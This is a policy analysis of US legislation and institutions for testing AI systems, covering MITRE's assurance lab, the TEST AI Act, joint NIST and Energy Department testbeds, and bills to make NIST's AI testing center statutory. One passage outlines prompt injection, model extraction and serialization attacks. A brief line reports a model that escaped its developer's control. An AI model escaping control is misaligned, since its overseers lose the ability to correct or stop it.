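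At the opening, MITRE invited "federal agencies, and soon private companies" to bring in their systems. It had already worked on AI for about ten years. Miles Thompson, who leads its assurance work, told FedScoop that with the laboratory, "we're going to provide this as a service now". He told Tysons Reporter that more than 200 MITRE employees would support the laboratory and that the space could hold 50 people at a time (*Federal research nonprofit opens lab for evaluating artificial intelligence at Tysons HQ*).

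### Who pays MITRE

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded MITRE in 1958 to work on an air defense system. Today MITRE runs six of the country's 41 federally funded research and development centers. These are private organizations that do long-term research for an agency when neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do it as well. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also such centers.

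Marcy Gallo of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains the arrangement in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). A center gets unusual access to government and company data, including trade secrets. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for federal research contracts. Centers can also pay and hire more flexibly than the civil service, which helps in a field where the government struggles to recruit.

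MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025) describes a two-step process for funding a center. First, the agency and the operator sign a sponsoring agreement, usually for five years, that defines the center's mission. Then the agency orders specific work through contracts and tasking statements and pays for it from its own budget. Before renewing the agreement, the agency must review whether it still needs the center and whether the operator has performed well. Other agencies may also order work if they can't get it from the private sector.

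Congress therefore controls most of MITRE's income only indirectly, by setting the budgets of the agencies that hire it. It does limit the staff time that the Defense Department can buy from its centers each year. Gallo's figures add up to about $2.4 billion in federal research money spent by MITRE's six centers in fiscal 2024. The Defense Department's center accounted for 60 percent of that, and the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST accounted for 1 percent.

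The McLean laboratory seems to have received no appropriation of its own. In December 2025, MITRE listed its AI Lab among "MITRE's investments", which suggests it paid for the laboratory itself. An earmark is possible but unlikely, because members of Congress who win money for a local project usually say so at the ribbon-cutting. Taxpayers still covered much of the cost indirectly, since nearly all of MITRE's annual revenue, about $2.4 billion when it opened the laboratory, must have come from federal work.

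Agencies that want tests probably don't need a new contract either. FedScoop reported that they can use MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox, a computing system the laboratory also uses, through existing contracts with any of the six centers. This makes it easy to start a test without waiting for Congress, but it also means the laboratory depends on agencies continuing to order work.

### The laboratory after 2024

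Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said at the opening that the laboratory could be a "blueprint for a national network" of similar facilities. A healthcare AI assurance laboratory based on the blueprint opened at the University of Massachusetts 16 days later, on 10 April 2024, so MITRE and the university must have planned it well before the ceremony. No other laboratories based on the blueprint appear in MITRE's August slides.

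In June 2024, MITRE held a meeting on assurance with officials from several agencies. MITRE's summary, *AI Assurance* (2024), cites a poll in which 48 percent of Americans believed that AI was safe and secure. At the laboratory's opening, MITRE had used similar polling to explain why the country needed it. Testing can make systems more trustworthy, but it won't do much for public trust if only the client sees the report.

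On 22 December 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to MITRE for two new AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST said it would rely on existing resources. The award will support AI tool development as well as some evaluation.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also worked with MITRE on a set of trial projects. Their paper, *NIH AI Assurance Lab Pilot* (2026), found that medical researchers often build their own tools because they lack standard test methods and benchmarks, and it recommended a permanent AI assurance laboratory for NIH. The gap may well be real, but MITRE has an interest in the recommendation because it already runs one of the health department's two research centers and would be an obvious choice to run the new laboratory.

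In April 2025, MITRE announced 442 layoffs, just under 5 percent of its staff, mainly at the headquarters that houses the laboratory. A spokesperson blamed "lost or canceled contracts", according to FFXnow's *Federal contractors in Tysons, Reston to lay off workers*. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, linked the layoffs to cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. The canceled contracts that FFXnow named included health equity research and "visioning support services" for the tax agency, but no AI testing. It is unclear whether the laboratory lost any staff.

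The laboratory lost one source of demand in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. MITRE's slides had cited the order as a reason that agencies needed the laboratory.

The public record suggests that the laboratory remained open in 2026. That spring, the *AI Assurance* web page still described it as leading MITRE's work in the field. MITRE's *Supercharging Government Innovation* (2026) offered the Sandbox, with 248 advanced Nvidia chips, to government and industry. MITRE has not published how many systems it has tested, so it's hard to know how busy the laboratory is.

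### What the endorsement was worth

The praise may have made it easier for officials to choose MITRE despite private contractors' long-standing complaint that federally funded centers take work from them. The contractors' trade association, the Professional Services Council, claims that companies are at least as good as the centers at systems engineering, the work of making complex systems meet their requirements. MITRE runs four of the five centers that Gallo lists under systems engineering. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a group of business advisers to the Defense Department, agreed that companies could now provide most of the centers' technical services. But it still saw good reasons to use a center where a company would have a conflict of interest or would see its competitors' secrets, and testing AI products often involves both problems.

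There is no good evidence that the endorsement brought in work. NIST's award came 21 months later, after Republicans had taken over the White House, when praise from three Democrats probably counted for less with agencies. NIST had sponsored MITRE's cybersecurity center since 2014, and NIH belongs to a department that already had a MITRE center. These relationships explain the new work better than the endorsement does.

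The endorsement also didn't give the lawmakers any control over MITRE. MITRE doesn't have to give them a list of the systems it has tested, publish unfavorable results, or help small companies. Its duties come from its contracts and the federal rules for research centers. When agencies canceled MITRE's contracts a year later, the endorsement did not replace the lost income.

### Local interest and the national laboratories

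Lawmakers often have local reasons to support testing facilities. MITRE employs thousands of people, many of them in Northern Virginia, where Beyer and Connolly had their districts. Beyer welcomed the laboratory as good for the region. The same motive could apply to the TEST AI Act, which would give the Energy Department's laboratories a role in testing. At least four of the bill's five original Senate sponsors come from states with such laboratories.

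| Senator | Laboratories in the state | Their federally funded research, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Luján, New Mexico | Los Alamos, Sandia | $8.5 billion |
| Blackburn, Tennessee | Oak Ridge | $2.1 billion |
| Risch, Idaho | Idaho | $1.6 billion |
| Durbin, Illinois | Argonne, Fermi | $1.5 billion |

According to Gallo's figures, these six laboratories did 64 percent of the federally funded research at the department's 16 contractor-run laboratories. The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 16 laboratories have their headquarters in 12 states, which elect 24 of the 100 senators. If the bill's five signers had been chosen at random, the chance that at least four came from those states would be about 1 percent.

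But this doesn't show that the senators were mainly after money, because senators from these states also know more than most about what the laboratories can do, and the expertise is concentrated there. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, 12 of the 41 centers did about 80 percent of the centers' research that year. Five of those 12 are in the table. A senator from Vermont who wanted AI tests on very large computers, run by people with security clearances, would have to send much of the work to the same places.

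This reply is strong for tests that involve nuclear secrets or enormous models. It is weaker for everyday government software, because a large research budget is little evidence of skill in testing AI, and much of Los Alamos's budget goes to nuclear weapons. A system that sorts benefit claims needs caseworkers and good data far more than a supercomputer. MITRE has a better claim to this work, since the Social Security Administration already co-sponsors one of its centers. Its advantage is its access and independence, since a private company could buy the same equipment.

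Support from members with nothing local to gain is better evidence that they value the testing itself. Young's bill would create testbeds with the national laboratories, none of which are in his state, Indiana. Even when speaking at MITRE, Warner didn't argue for gathering the government's AI experts there. He said policymakers were still deciding whether to put them in one place or spread them across agencies, and he mentioned NIST and the White House science office as possible places.

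## How a testbed bill creates a facility

A bill can order named officials to set up a testing facility by a certain date. Two Senate bills and one House draft would do this for AI testbeds run jointly by NIST and the Energy Department. They mostly specify which officials must cooperate, what the testbeds are for, and when Congress gets a report. None names a site or provides money for equipment.

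### The steps in the TEST AI Act

The *TEST AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025, S. 1633) would have NIST's director run a pilot program to assess whether testbeds are a feasible and advisable way to develop "measurement standards" for AI systems that federal agencies use. The bill doesn't define "measurement standards", but the term presumably means agreed ways of measuring things like reliability. The main product would therefore be test methods, which NIST would try out in the testbed.

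The Commerce and Energy secretaries would first sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between agencies. The memorandum would give NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's staff and facilities, but only to the extent the Energy Secretary decides is necessary. The two secretaries would have to reassess the memorandum every two years.

The Commerce Secretary would then set up a working group of at most ten people. Commerce, Energy and NIST would each have a seat, and those three members would choose the representatives of companies and universities. Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not serve. The bill reserves no seat for agencies that only use AI, such as one that pays disability benefits, even though the pilot concerns their systems.

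The working group would write a strategy listing the measurement standards it considers necessary. These would have to cover reliability, performance, capability, interpretability, security (including a tendency to leak data), privacy, data bias, and the limits within which a system is suitable for use. The group would also specify in the strategy which systems to start with and how to judge the pilot. The Commerce Department would have to post the strategy online, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish any other document.

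NIST would then develop the testbeds in line with the strategy, demonstrate some measurement standards on them, and report to Congress. The deadlines in the table run from the day the bill becomes law, assuming everyone takes the full time allowed.

| Step | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Commerce and Energy sign the agreement | 180 |
| Commerce sets up the working group | 270 |
| The working group finishes the strategy | 635 |
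| NIST has the testbeds | 730 |
| NIST completes the first demonstration | No deadline |
| NIST reports to Congress | 180 days after the demonstration |

On this timetable NIST would have 95 days to build testbeds that follow the strategy. That may be enough to set up software on existing computers, but it is very little time to hire specialists or equip a secure room. NIST has a seat on the working group and could start from early drafts, so the schedule is difficult but not impossible. The missing deadline for the demonstration matters more, because without a demonstration NIST never has to send Congress a report.

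### A benefits system goes through the testbed

Suppose the working group chooses the hypothetical system that sorts disability claims as one of the first to test. The agency supplies the version it uses, the 5,000 old claims with the caseworkers' decisions, and a statement that the system is intended to choose which claims a caseworker reads first. NIST also needs a secure computer for the medical records, perhaps one at a national laboratory.

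NIST's testers now have to turn the eight properties into measurements. They might do it as follows, again with invented results.

| Property | One way to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Compare the sorting with caseworkers' decisions | 95 percent agreement |
| Reliability | Sort the same 5,000 claims twice | 100 claims sorted differently |
| Capability | Try claims in which two doctors disagree | 70 percent agreement |
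| Interpretability | Remove the document the system cites as its reason, then sort again | Sorting changes for 120 of 200 claims |
| Security | Plant fake identity numbers and try to extract them | 3 of 1,000 attempts succeed |
| Privacy | Check what the vendor does with the claims | Vendor keeps copies for 30 days |
| Data bias | Compare the training claims with all claims | Rural claimants make up 8 percent of the training claims and 20 percent of all claims |
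| Bounds of use | Count errors by type of claim | Too few handwritten claims to judge |

Several of these results are easy to misread. The interpretability test doesn't show that 80 explanations were false, because other documents in those files may have supported the same sorting. The performance score treats the caseworkers' old decisions as correct, so a system that copies those decisions will score well even if caseworkers were too hard on claimants with back pain. The data bias measurement won't detect this either, because back-pain claims may appear in the right proportion and still have been decided unfairly. To check for this, NIST would need a new panel to decide a sample of the claims again.

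The testers also have to find out whether each measurement works, which is the pilot's main purpose. A second team might repeat the tests on the same system. If the first team finds that 2.0 percent of claims change between runs and the second finds 2.2 percent, the reliability test is close to usable. If the teams get 60 percent and 35 percent on interpretability, they are probably measuring different things. Finding that a property can't be measured yet would be a valid result for a feasibility pilot.

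The testbed produces a method that has been tried out for measuring reliability and perhaps a few other properties, along with results that officials, companies and academics review. The agency gets no certificate, because the bill sets no pass mark. It could keep using a system that performed badly, but it would know to send handwritten claims straight to a caseworker. Other agencies would not have to use the method.

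### How the bill changed after 2023

The U.S. Congress' *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2024) contains both the original text and a committee's rewrite. The original was broader and set no deadlines. Its testbeds were to examine misuse of AI, particularly in the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and to support federal oversight, including of commercial systems. Senator Ben Ray Luján's office also listed the reliability of "commercial and federal AI systems" among its goals.

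The committee's 2024 version turned this into a pilot that would start within a year, end after seven years, and focus on systems that federal agencies used or were considering. It kept the classified testbeds and added red-teaming and blue-teaming, in which experts review a system's defenses and help its owner fix them. A separate part covered foreign visitors to the national laboratories. The committee approved this version on 31 July 2024, but Cantwell did not formally report it to the full Senate until 17 December, 17 days before that Congress ended.

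The 2025 bill drops the provisions on classified testbeds, red-teaming, weapons and visitors, along with the end date. It adds a working group, a public strategy and eight properties. Durbin said in May 2025 that the testbeds would help to "protect against misuse" (Office of Sen. Durbin, 2025), but the bill no longer mentions misuse. Testing for data leaks would cover a small part of misuse.

Both earlier versions provided for NIST to have whatever access to the Energy Department was necessary, but did not specify who would decide what was necessary. The 2025 bill gives that decision to the Energy Secretary. This small change could have large effects because the Secretary runs the laboratories and has other uses for them.

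The bill now suits everyday government software better but does less about the malicious users who worried Risch. NIST doesn't strictly need it to build a testbed. The agency's governing law already has a subsection on AI testbeds, which the 2023 text would have rewritten and the 2024 version would have repealed, and its Dioptra test platform is older than any of these bills. S. 1633 would add a timetable and a formal claim on the Energy Department's help.

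Luján introduced S. 1633 on 7 May 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In July 2026, the bill tracker in PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* still listed it as introduced.

### The joint program in the Future of AI Innovation Act

Under sections 102 to 105 of S. 3952, Young and Cantwell's U.S. Senate bill, the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary would jointly establish a testbed program within a year of enactment, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. They would not have to wait for a working group or a strategy. The program would cover AI systems in general, so a hospital's diagnostic software could qualify as easily as an agency's.

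The departments would have to use existing solutions "to the maximum extent practicable", and they could use a program that was already running when the bill became law. This makes sense because the laboratories have large computers, but it would also let the departments meet the deadline largely by renaming work they already do.

The bill would require tests to be designed at high, medium and low computing intensity. For the claims system, a high-intensity test could sort all 5,000 old claims 20 times, which takes 100,000 runs and shows in detail how much the results vary. A medium-intensity test could sort them once, which takes 5,000 runs and measures agreement with the caseworkers to within about 0.6 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. A low-intensity test could sort a random sample of 500 claims, which uses a tenth of the computing of a single full pass and is accurate to within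 about 1.9 points. The sample would be enough for a county office choosing between two products that differ by ten points. The bill would also have the departments research ways to reduce the computing that tests need.

The program's list of priorities starts with security risks. The first is "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", meaning the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human direction, followed by flaws in AI software, and then by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The departments could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary. They would have to consider how their tests apply to models that are trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and could contribute to a pandemic or a biological weapon. The bill also requires a hackathon, where participants would look for security weaknesses.

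Senator Todd Young's office said the testbeds would "accelerate groundbreaking AI innovation", and Axios mentioned breakthroughs in quantum computing and robotics. These descriptions go beyond testing because Section 103 would also let the departments use the program for research on new materials, energy storage and manufacturing, with AI as the researcher's tool rather than the thing under test. Both testing and research need the big computers, and the bill has no rule for dividing computer time between them.

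Another aim is to encourage a "third-party ecosystem" of testers outside the government and the AI companies. Automated tests that anyone can reproduce should help, because a small testing firm could run them instead of developing its own. But the bill's only measures of the program's success are how much collaboration it encourages and how much it increases the use of AI. Neither shows whether the tests predict real failures. If a testbed correctly showed that a popular diagnostic tool missed tumors, and hospitals stopped buying it, the program would look worse on the second measure.

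The departments would also offer voluntary tests to vendors of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and to vendors of virtual agents and robots built on them. The vendor would decide which of the material it supplied was confidential, and only the vendor and NIST could see that material. Read literally, this rule would bar the national laboratories' scientists from seeing it, even though they are supposed to run many of the tests. This looks like a drafting mistake, but the departments would need either a correction to the text or a lenient legal interpretation of it.

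### Who pays the national laboratories

Section 104 of the U.S. Senate bill would require NIST and other agencies to pay for the Energy Department resources they use, including computers the government already owns, through reimbursable agreements. This would keep the department's laboratories from having to fund another agency's tests out of their research budgets, and it might discourage NIST from running wasteful tests.

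The bill lets "the Secretary" waive payment if this serves the Commerce Department's missions. It doesn't specify which secretary, but the wording suggests Commerce, which would then be waiving a debt owed by its own agency. Under the next subsection, nothing here lets Commerce use the Energy Department's "monetary resources". Energy's lawyers could argue that a waiver breaks this rule because free computing time costs the department money. Commerce's lawyers could reply that computer time isn't money, and that the waiver would otherwise be useless. Commerce probably has the better argument, but a laboratory with a full schedule would have good reason to challenge a waiver.

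The progress report in section 105 is due within a year of enactment, the same deadline as for starting the program, so it could describe a program that has only just begun. It would list the agreements, project schedules and expected products, and give the total value of the agreements. A total near zero would be an early sign suggesting that little testing was going on. Congress would not get findings until an evaluation three years after the program starts, which could be four years after enactment. The program would end seven years after enactment.

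The U.S. Senate bill had not advanced past introduction as of September 2026. Cantwell has since released wider principles for AI regulation that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The House draft

Obernolte and Trahan borrowed most of this program for sections 401 to 403 of the U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft. The draft keeps the joint leadership, the deadlines, the three levels of computing, the classified testbeds and the weak measures of success. It leaves out the materials research, so the testbeds should stay more focused on testing.

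The draft also fixes two faults in the Senate text. It would let everyone working on the program, including national laboratory staff, see a vendor's confidential material, and it names the Commerce Secretary as the official who may waive payment. It keeps the rule against using the Energy Department's money, so the argument over free computing time would remain.

The rest of the draft is a bigger problem for the testbeds, because it would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for "productive dialogue". Two of the commission's three chairs, Foushee and Lieu, have proposed AI testing measures of their own. Carson, who supported the TEST AI Act, also objected to the block on state laws. The testbed program could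 therefore fail because of the dispute over state laws, even though few people seem to dislike the program itself.

### Where the process could break down

Funding is the most likely problem. The House draft would authorize $100 million a year for the federal testing center, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, but neither it nor the testbed sections of the two Senate bills name a sum for the testbeds. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found that the 2024 versions of both Senate bills would cause no automatic spending, but it did not estimate what they would need from annual appropriations. The same document did estimate a cost for a heat illness bill that named $5 million a year, putting it at $22 million over five years.

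The order of steps in the TEST AI Act makes this worse. NIST would have to build a testbed and complete a demonstration before it had to recommend, in its report to Congress, what funding and staff the program needs. Ten specialists at a hypothetical $250,000 each, plus $600,000 of computing, would cost $3.1 million a year. That isn't much for the federal government, but NIST would have to take the money from another program.

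Access to models is a smaller problem for the TEST AI Act than for the other two texts, because the pilot concerns systems that agencies already use. But the claims agency may only be able to submit claims to the vendor's servers and read the results. NIST can measure performance and reliability that way, but it can't check the training data for bias unless the vendor hands the data over, which the bill doesn't require. In the joint program, vendors could decline to take part, and those who expect bad results have the most reason to do so. The Senate bill also states that nobody has to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information.

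The two departments could also disagree. Under the TEST AI Act, NIST leads the pilot while the Energy Secretary controls access to the laboratories. The other texts put the departments jointly in charge and don't say who decides if they disagree. Both also order the Commerce Secretary to prevent duplication of the laboratories' own research, so Energy could easily object to any NIST test that resembles its scientists' current work. Signed agreements for fixed amounts of computer time would prevent many of these disputes, provided NIST could pay for the time.

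Tests may also go out of date before anyone uses them. If NIST finished its first demonstration on the last day allowed for building the testbeds, its report could arrive 910 days (about two and a half years) after enactment. By then, the claims system's vendor might have replaced the underlying model more than once, and the measured error rates would apply to software that nobody runs. The eight properties should stay relevant much longer, since agencies will care about reliability and privacy whatever model they buy.

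The Senate bill and the House draft offer the best protection against outdated tests by calling for automated tests where practicable. NIST could rerun a test whenever the vendor changed the model, although it would need new claims once the old ones had leaked into training data. Both texts also let the departments add new dangers to the list of security priorities without going back to Congress. The TEST AI Act has only a general instruction to build an "iterative process", and its working group would have no duty to update the strategy.

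## Bills to put the federal AI testing center into law

Unlike the joint testbeds, the federal AI testing center at NIST already exists and tests models, but no law establishes it. One Senate bill and three House texts would establish a center in law, but they differ in the kind of center they would create.

### What the center lacks without a statute

The center's mission is not fixed, and any commerce secretary could change it with a press statement. In 2024 the center was supposed to study AI safety, run safety evaluations and write guidance on subjects such as detecting AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new mission in a Commerce Department press statement. He said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" and that the center would become industry's main contact in government for testing commercial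 AI.

Its place in government isn't protected either. As of November 2026, the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. People who rely on an evaluation need to know that it reflects the measurements and not what the administration hoped to find. A statute could specify who appoints the center's director, what the director must report to Congress, and where staff can complain if somebody pressures them. It still couldn't stop a president from taking an interest in the Commerce Department's work, since the president runs the executive branch.

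The center's funding is also insecure, since the Commerce Department could lawfully spend less on it than Congress allowed for fiscal 2026. An authorization would at least give the center's supporters an official figure to cite when appropriators provide less.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act, clause by clause

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, according to the unofficial bill tracker wtfvote.us (*To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Members worked from the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaces the entire original text.

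The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days from enactment to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The center would be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, again abbreviated CAISI. The Secretary could also study whether to move the center elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. The bill doesn't authorize the Secretary to carry out such a move, which would probably require another law.

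The director would have seven duties, starting with improving the security of AI systems and reducing the risk of misuse. The invented system that sorts disability claims can illustrate three of the threats the bill lists. A claimant could attempt prompt injection by typing an instruction to the software into a free-text box. Someone could attempt model extraction by submitting thousands of made-up claims and training a copy of the system on the answers. In a serialization attack, the vendor downloads a model file containing malicious code, which runs when the software opens the file. The list also includes tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules.

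The director would also set up a process for voluntary agreements that would let the center test developers' systems for risks to national or economic security. These risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers located in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran could not take part.

These tests could be classified, which would expand the center's work, because NIST currently describes it as leading unclassified evaluations. For example, a developer might want to know whether an unreleased model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Testers without clearances can check the model's answers against published physics, but only testers with access to classified information can recognize a correct step that the government has never published. Those testers couldn't tell the developer which answer worried them unless some of the developer's staff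 also had clearances.

The center would have to evaluate American systems and those of foreign adversaries, whether or not their developers had signed agreements. It might be able to test only the public version of a closed model. Its remaining duties would be to help NIST's laboratories with voluntary standards, find out whether companies adopt them, compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, and do anything else its general aims require.

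Most of these duties concern "covered" AI systems, a term the bill largely leaves the center to define. Within 180 days, the center must publish a definition that identifies the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security, in coordination with intelligence, cybersecurity and White House science officials. This is sensible because a threshold written into law would soon be out of date, but it also means a director could legally shrink the center's work by defining the term narrowly. The claims system would probably not count as covered, although the director could still choose to evaluate it as a "relevant" system.

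The center could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the Vice President's salary. The Secretary could also hire as many ordinary employees as necessary. The cap on experts matters because ordinary government pay is a large part of why AI specialists are hard to recruit. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that the right number was not yet clear. NIST's existing hiring law also has a cap of 15. The Great American AI Act draft would set no cap for the center and abolish NIST's.

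Anything a company gives the center would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the center could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. This restriction is in tension with Obernolte's hope that the center will supply a "regulatory toolbox". If a developer told the center that its medical model sometimes recommends the wrong dose, the Food and Drug Administration could run its own tests using the center's method, but it could not act against the developer based on that disclosure.

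The House Science Committee described the bill as "prohibiting the Center from exercising regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill's clause is weaker, providing only that this section of the law gives the director no such authority. Congress could therefore grant such authority in another law without repealing this one.

The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This might give the center more influence, but it would not prevent the informal reporting that the Associated Press described. The bill gives the director neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. Congress would get an annual report on the center's budget, goals, measures of success and staff shortages.

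The whole section would expire five years after enactment, though a commerce secretary could then keep the center running without a statute, as it runs now. The bill authorizes funding through fiscal 2032, which ends in September 2032. If the President signed it in early January 2027, the section would expire nearly nine months before the funding authorization ended.

### How the four versions differ

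The alternatives to H.R. 9363 are section 101 of Young and Cantwell's Senate bill (S. 3952), section 101 of Lieu's House bill (H.R. 8516), and section 102 of Obernolte and Trahan's congressional discussion draft.

| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Measure AI risks and support US leadership | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | Advance the measurement of reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety | Support US leadership, speed up secure adoption, reduce national security risks |
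| Risks covered | Misuse, attacks on models, threats to national or economic security | Cyberattacks, weapons, synthetic content | Failures and misuse in general, including safety risks | Most of the Senate list, plus catastrophic risks from the most powerful models |
| Publication | Director may publish evaluations | Center publishes security tools and may release aggregated information | No specific rule for evaluations | Center must publish summaries of audit findings |
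| Powers | No regulatory power | No new enforcement power | No regulatory power; cannot demand data | Licenses auditors, refers cases to the Attorney General, may charge fees |
| Term | 5 years | No end date | 6 years | 3 years |

Young and Cantwell's Senate bill would have the center mainly help others test, by advising companies and producing materials that agencies could use for their own evaluations. Under Obernolte's bill, the center would do more of the testing itself, with national security as the priority. An agency choosing software to sort benefit claims would probably get more help from the center in the Senate bill, and the National Security Council would get more from the one in Obernolte's.

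Obernolte's bill has seven duties, the Senate bill has 17 and the draft has 27. Both longer lists include identifying occupations that need more AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud, which have little to do with testing. A director with a small staff couldn't do 27 things well, and the draft offers little guidance on which to do first. Lieu mostly avoided this problem by listing activities that the center "may" carry out.

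His bill would also do the most to protect the staff from political pressure. It would apply the government's scientific integrity rules to the center and let employees, outside researchers and the public report violations anonymously. H.R. 9363 would only send publications through NIST's usual internal review, where the director finds it practicable. The draft doesn't require the center to be in NIST, so a secretary could presumably put it elsewhere in the department.

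The Senate bill and H.R. 8516 would both create a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups to support the center. Under the Senate bill, NIST's director would have to consult the consortium at least every quarter. H.R. 9363 would not create a consortium, and its director would only have to "seek to consult" outsiders. A consortium could slow a small center, but it would also give small companies a regular chance to object to tests that only the largest developers can afford.

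An expiry date forces Congress to review a center whose subject changes every few months. It also makes the center a less attractive employer and discourages measurements that take years to develop. Obernolte said in January that the work needed a long-term mission. The Senate bill, which sets no expiry date for the center, meets that need better than either of his own texts.

The draft's three-year term for the center is especially short because the largest developers would have up to a year to publish their first safety plans, which might leave the center only two years to supervise the system. The term would match the three-year block on state AI laws, perhaps so that Congress would have to reconsider both at once.

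### "Security" instead of "safety"

The 2024 version of Young and Cantwell's bill would have authorized the AI Safety Institute under that name, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. None of the 2026 texts has "safety" in the center's name. The word appears more than a dozen times in H.R. 8516's section on the center but nowhere in H.R. 9363.

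Security usually means protection against people who intend harm, while safety also covers accidents. A thief extracting identity numbers from the claims system would be a security failure. If the system wrongly turned away sick claimants because it misread their handwriting, that would be a safety failure but not a security failure. H.R. 8516 clearly covers both cases. H.R. 9363 covers the theft more clearly than the misreading. It would reach the misreading mainly through NIST's voluntary standards on reliability or a director's decision to investigate.

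The difference matters less for the most powerful models. The OpenAI incident in July looks like a safety failure, because the model had escaped its developer's control. But cyberattacks are also a security risk under H.R. 9363, whether a person or a model starts them, so a director could study loss of control under either bill.

The choice of words therefore seems mostly political. Obernolte cosponsored Lieu's bill, with its references to safety, in April 2026, so he can hardly object to the work itself. Two months later he introduced his own bill, which does not mention safety. By then, Lutnick had complained of "censorship and regulations" in his statement renaming the Safety Institute, and Cruz had called the institute radical. A bill about security was more likely to win over Republicans who shared their suspicions. In its list of the center's releases, NIST also uses the name AI Security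 Institute for Britain's equivalent body, which has done joint work with the American center.

Years from now, a director short of staff could still cite the law's wording as the reason for dropping work on everyday failures.

### Why the sponsors don't want a regulator

The best reason to keep the center from regulating is probably that it needs access to developers' models, and a developer that expects a fine for a bad result will share less, or nothing. The ban on using a developer's information for regulation also protects the developer from other agencies.

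This reason depends on testing being voluntary, because companies that can refuse need reassurance. A regulator with the legal power to demand a model would need their goodwill less. It might still get better information from willing developers, since a company can obey an order without sharing more than it requires.

A center without regulatory powers is also easier to get through Congress, partly because sponsors can cite the ban in response to objections like Cruz's. H.R. 9363 went only to the House Science Committee, which could approve it in a week. H.R. 8516, a much wider package, went to seven committees. A bill giving the center power over companies would probably also have needed approval from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much business regulation.

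The draft comes closest to creating a regulator. The center would license private auditors to examine developers of the most powerful models, discipline auditors who break the rules, and refer the auditors' findings to the Attorney General. It could also charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers. One safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

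These powers could conflict with the draft's confidentiality clause, which closely resembles the one in H.R. 9363. A developer sued over a bad audit could argue that the clause bars any government from using information from the audit to regulate the developer. The Attorney General could reply that enforcing a law is different from regulating, or that the information came from the auditor. The Attorney General might well win, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by exempting audits from the clause.

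### What optional publication would mean

Published methods and results best justify public money for the center, but H.R. 9363 would require it to publish very little. The center would have to publish its definition of a covered AI system, but its director could keep every evaluation private. The annual report would go to two congressional committees, and the bill would not require its public release. The public would still benefit from voluntary standards and from developers fixing faults found in private tests.

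There are good reasons to give the director some discretion. A detailed report on how a model helped testers with a dangerous virus would help other people do the same. Publishing a security flaw before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. And some developers would stop cooperating if every bad result became public.

But the consent rule could skew what the public sees. The center can publish anything about an open-weight model it downloads. With a closed American model, it would need the developer's consent to publish any information the developer provided, and it's unclear whether that includes scores the center measured through special access. A cautious director would ask for consent, which the developer could refuse. The center's public record could then consist largely of evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, which would be of little use to an American hospital considering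 a closed model.

Developers would also be more likely to consent to publication when the results were good. Suppose the center tests ten models under voluntary agreements. Seven do well and three do badly, and only the developers of the seven agree to publication. The public sees only favorable reports, so it may conclude that nearly all models are fine.

A list of the models tested would do much to correct this. Buyers would notice the three missing reports and ask why. A developer with a mediocre result might prefer to publish it, because withholding it would suggest a worse one. The center could wait to list a model until its release, and it could leave out tests whose existence was classified. None of the four texts requires the center to keep such a list. The draft's summaries of audit findings would help less, because they could show that three in ten developers had serious problems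 without naming them.

H.R. 9363 would let a future director withhold all of the center's evaluations. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had already stopped publishing its research, although NIST lists a draft guide from the center that is open for comment until February 2027.

### The bills in December 2026

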